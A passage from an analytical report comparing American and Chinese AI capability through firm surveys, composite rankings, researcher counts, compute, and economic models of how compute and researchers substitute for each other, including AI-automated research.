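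RAND also found that the two industries are technically very similar. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, was the most common architecture in both countries, used by 28 percent of American firms and 27 percent of Chinese ones. RAND found no sign that Chinese commercial firms were investing more in alternatives, as some American observers had feared. Similar shares of firms had published model weights, 15 percent in the United States and 17 percent in China, but in China they include the leading developers.

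These figures, which RAND collected in January and February 2026, are fairly rough. RAND more often lacked information about Chinese firms, so the Chinese numbers are minimums. People checked the AI agent's work on only 25 firms, and RAND kept the variables on which they and the agent agreed more than 90 percent of the time. Agreement on 23 of 25 firms is consistent with a true agreement rate as low as 74 percent. Such errors probably don't explain the difference between 61 and 26 percent, but they might explain the difference between 6 and 12 percent.

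It isn't clear that China leads in adoption either. CSIS compared three surveys. In the first, from July 2024, 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones used generative AI. In March 2025, McKinsey found practically no difference between Greater China and North America. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 26.3 percent of working-age Americans used AI, compared with 15.4 percent of working-age Chinese. China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2 million operating in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States, but many factory robots repeat a fixed program and use no AI.

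### Whether the frontier decides the other races

The main objection to this view is that a country with much better models could win the other races too. If an AI could do research better than people, it could design robots, write factory software and find ways to make chips, and China's progress in those fields would be worth much less. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, accepts that most countries can manage without a frontier model of their own. But it calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, compute and talent help determine which of them dominates.

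This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that better models will speed up the physical industries. They may not, because factories take years to build and experiments with real machines can't be rushed. Chan says American companies already make the best AI models for robots and the best self-driving software, but may struggle to manufacture robots at China's scale.

Second, the leader must turn its advantage into something lasting before the follower catches up. oiip also describes a "rubber-band dynamic," in which open models keep getting close to the frontier within months. If China can match each new American model after six months, the United States has six months to secure a lasting advantage. That is very little time to build an industry, but it could be enough for a decisive advance in AI research if AI does most of the work.

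The two countries' goals also overlap more than separate races would suggest. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI too, as Chan acknowledges, and American companies sell plenty of ordinary business software. The idea of separate races describes the Chinese government's priorities better than those of China's leading AI developers.

### Composite rankings

Some rankings combine conflicting measures into a single score. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool does this with dozens of indicators, including papers, investment and legislation. Such rankings convert the indicators to a common scale, multiply each by a weight and add the results.

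A simple way to normalize three indicators from the first table is to give the leading country 100 points on each and the other country a proportional score.

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers | 83 | 100 |
| Patents | 16 | 100 |
| Compute | 100 | 14 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **66** | **71** |
| **Total with 40% for compute and 30% for each of the others** | **70** | **66** |

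China ranks first when the three measures are weighted equally, at 33 percent each, but the United States ranks first once compute counts for more than 37 percent. The right weight can't be determined from the data. Stanford lets users set their own weights, so they can at least see that the ranking depends on this choice.

Adjusting for population can also reverse the ranking. The United States is far ahead in Microsoft's figures for the share of working-age people who use AI, but CSIS calculates that the same figures imply 150.4 million users in China and 57.9 million in the United States.

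Adding the scores also lets a strength in one area make up for any weakness in another. With equal weights, a country with 100 points for researchers, 100 for patents and no chips would score 67, more than the United States, even though it couldn't train a model.

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge eight layers of technology separately instead of combining them into a total. They consider China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. They consider the G7+, their name for a group of rich countries, dominant in chips, cloud computing and digital services and slightly ahead in communications networks. They judge the two sides level in AI models. This is more useful than one number, but it doesn't compare China with the United States alone, which would do worse than the G7+ in some layers, such as chips, where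 it depends on factories in Taiwan.

### Does headcount predict capability?

By 2025 China had more elite researchers than the United States but still did not have the best model, so the number of elite researchers does not determine which country leads. China's share of researchers grew from each NeurIPS study to the next. Its lag on Epoch's index is shorter than it was in early 2024, but the lag has shrunk and grown repeatedly since then.

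South Korea is also evidence against a close connection between how many elite researchers a country has and whether it builds frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment found that South Korea keeps 77 percent of its elite researchers and that its university KAIST is the world's third-largest producer of them, yet the country has not had a model at the frontier. DeepSeek built V3 with about 150 researchers and engineers. A developer probably needs a few hundred very good people, and the United States and China each have many times that number, so having more may make little difference without the compute to test their ideas.

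This is not a proper statistical test. It covers only a few countries and three conferences, and researchers who joined the field recently may not have had time to affect the models.

### Researchers and compute as complements

Economists call two inputs complements if a shortage of one limits how much the other is worth. A researcher with an idea for a better training method needs chips to run the experiments that test it. Without those chips, hiring a second researcher only adds more untested ideas.

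Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F with a standard formula:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is the compute available for research, L is the researchers' work and γ is the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if below 1. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ). The table shows what happens to research effort if γ is one half and the researchers' work grows while compute stays the same.

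| σ | Twice as much work | 100 times as much work |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.5 times the effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 1.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

The value of σ makes little difference when the amount of work doubles, unless σ is close to zero, but it matters enormously when the work grows a hundredfold. If σ is 0.7, no number of researchers could raise the effort to more than about five times its original level.

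The formula may also explain why China's lead in researchers hasn't produced a lead in models. With σ at 1 and the two inputs equally important, the American advantage in compute gives the United States about 2.4 times as much research effort as China. China would need six times as many elite researchers as it has now to match that. This is only an illustration, since it uses national totals and nobody knows how much compute each country devotes to research.

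Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they used the raw amount of compute, σ was 2.58, which means researchers and compute can easily replace each other. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best models, σ was about zero, which means extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

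The answers differ because compute became much cheaper over the decade while frontier models became much larger. Companies shifted spending from staff to compute. If they did so because compute had become cheaper, staff and compute are substitutes. But a single frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages, so if companies spent more on experiments anyway, they probably had no good alternative.

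The second version seems closer to how frontier research works, because a method that helps a small model sometimes fails on a large one. But the data are too weak to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on one report about OpenAI, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI cites an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. The history of AI suggests easier substitution, because the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the article replied that the ratio would have changed anyway, since compute became so much cheaper. That history rules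 out perfect complements, but it is consistent with a σ somewhat below 1.

China's experience is also mixed on whether researchers can substitute for compute. They can reduce the need for it by designing more efficient models, but Moonshot reportedly expects much longer gaps between releases if it loses its overseas chips, even though it would keep all its researchers.

### When AI does the research

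Once AI can do a researcher's job, a country with more chips can add more research labor by running more copies of the AI. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total research labor is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies a company can run.

This would quickly eliminate China's lead in headcount. Suppose both countries have AI systems that are equally good at research and use the same share of their compute to run them. If AI did as much research worldwide as all the elite human researchers do now, the combined human and AI total would be 34 + 72 = 106 for the United States and 41 + 10 = 51 for China. The two countries would be level once AI did about 11 percent as much research as those humans do now.

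Better AI models matter even if they replace no researchers, because they make human researchers more productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that each additional point on Epoch's index has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a five-point lead would make American researchers about one and a half times as productive as Chinese researchers, which would more than offset China's larger number of researchers. The calculation assumes that researchers in each country use only their own country's models, but Anthropic says Alibaba's engineers have been using Claude.

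Cunningham and colleagues also calculate that the effect would have to reach 15 percent per point before AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that it is still below that level but has been rising.

Human researchers could remain important for a long time if some tasks are hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so the tasks only people can do limit overall progress. More efficient models add labor to the tasks AI can already do, while more capable ones also reduce the number of tasks left for people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that if AI suddenly multiplies the number of researchers, finding ways for them all to work at once may become the bottleneck.

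### Matching measures to questions

| Question | Most useful measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the best model now? | Held-out benchmarks and broad indexes such as Epoch's | They leave out unreleased models |
| Who can build the best models in the next year or two? | Compute available to the leading developers, and how fast their models are improving | Nobody has a good count of rented chips |
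| Who will have the most capacity in the 2030s? | Researchers by workplace, retention, degrees and chip production | AI may do much of the researchers' work by then |
| Whose models do developers around the world build on? | Derivative models and tokens | Both miss most private use |
| Whose models do ordinary people use? | Weekly users and website traffic | Neither shows how much the models help |
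| Who benefits most from AI? | Use by companies and gains in productivity | Surveys conflict, and gains take years to appear |

The table omits papers and patents because other measures are better suited to each of these questions. The most-cited papers are still a good indicator of where published ideas come from.

Worldwide influence needs two rows because developers and ordinary users behave differently. By April 2026 Chinese models had drawn level with American ones on OpenRouter, but their share of global web traffic had risen only from about 3 percent in late 2024 to about 13 percent, according to RAND figures in Wenhua Zongheng. Price probably explains much of the difference. Developers pay for every token, while most people use free versions of chatbots. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) note in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* that these users never see what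 the models cost. Wang and Siler-Evans also doubt that China's more active AI diplomacy has much effect on which chatbot people choose.
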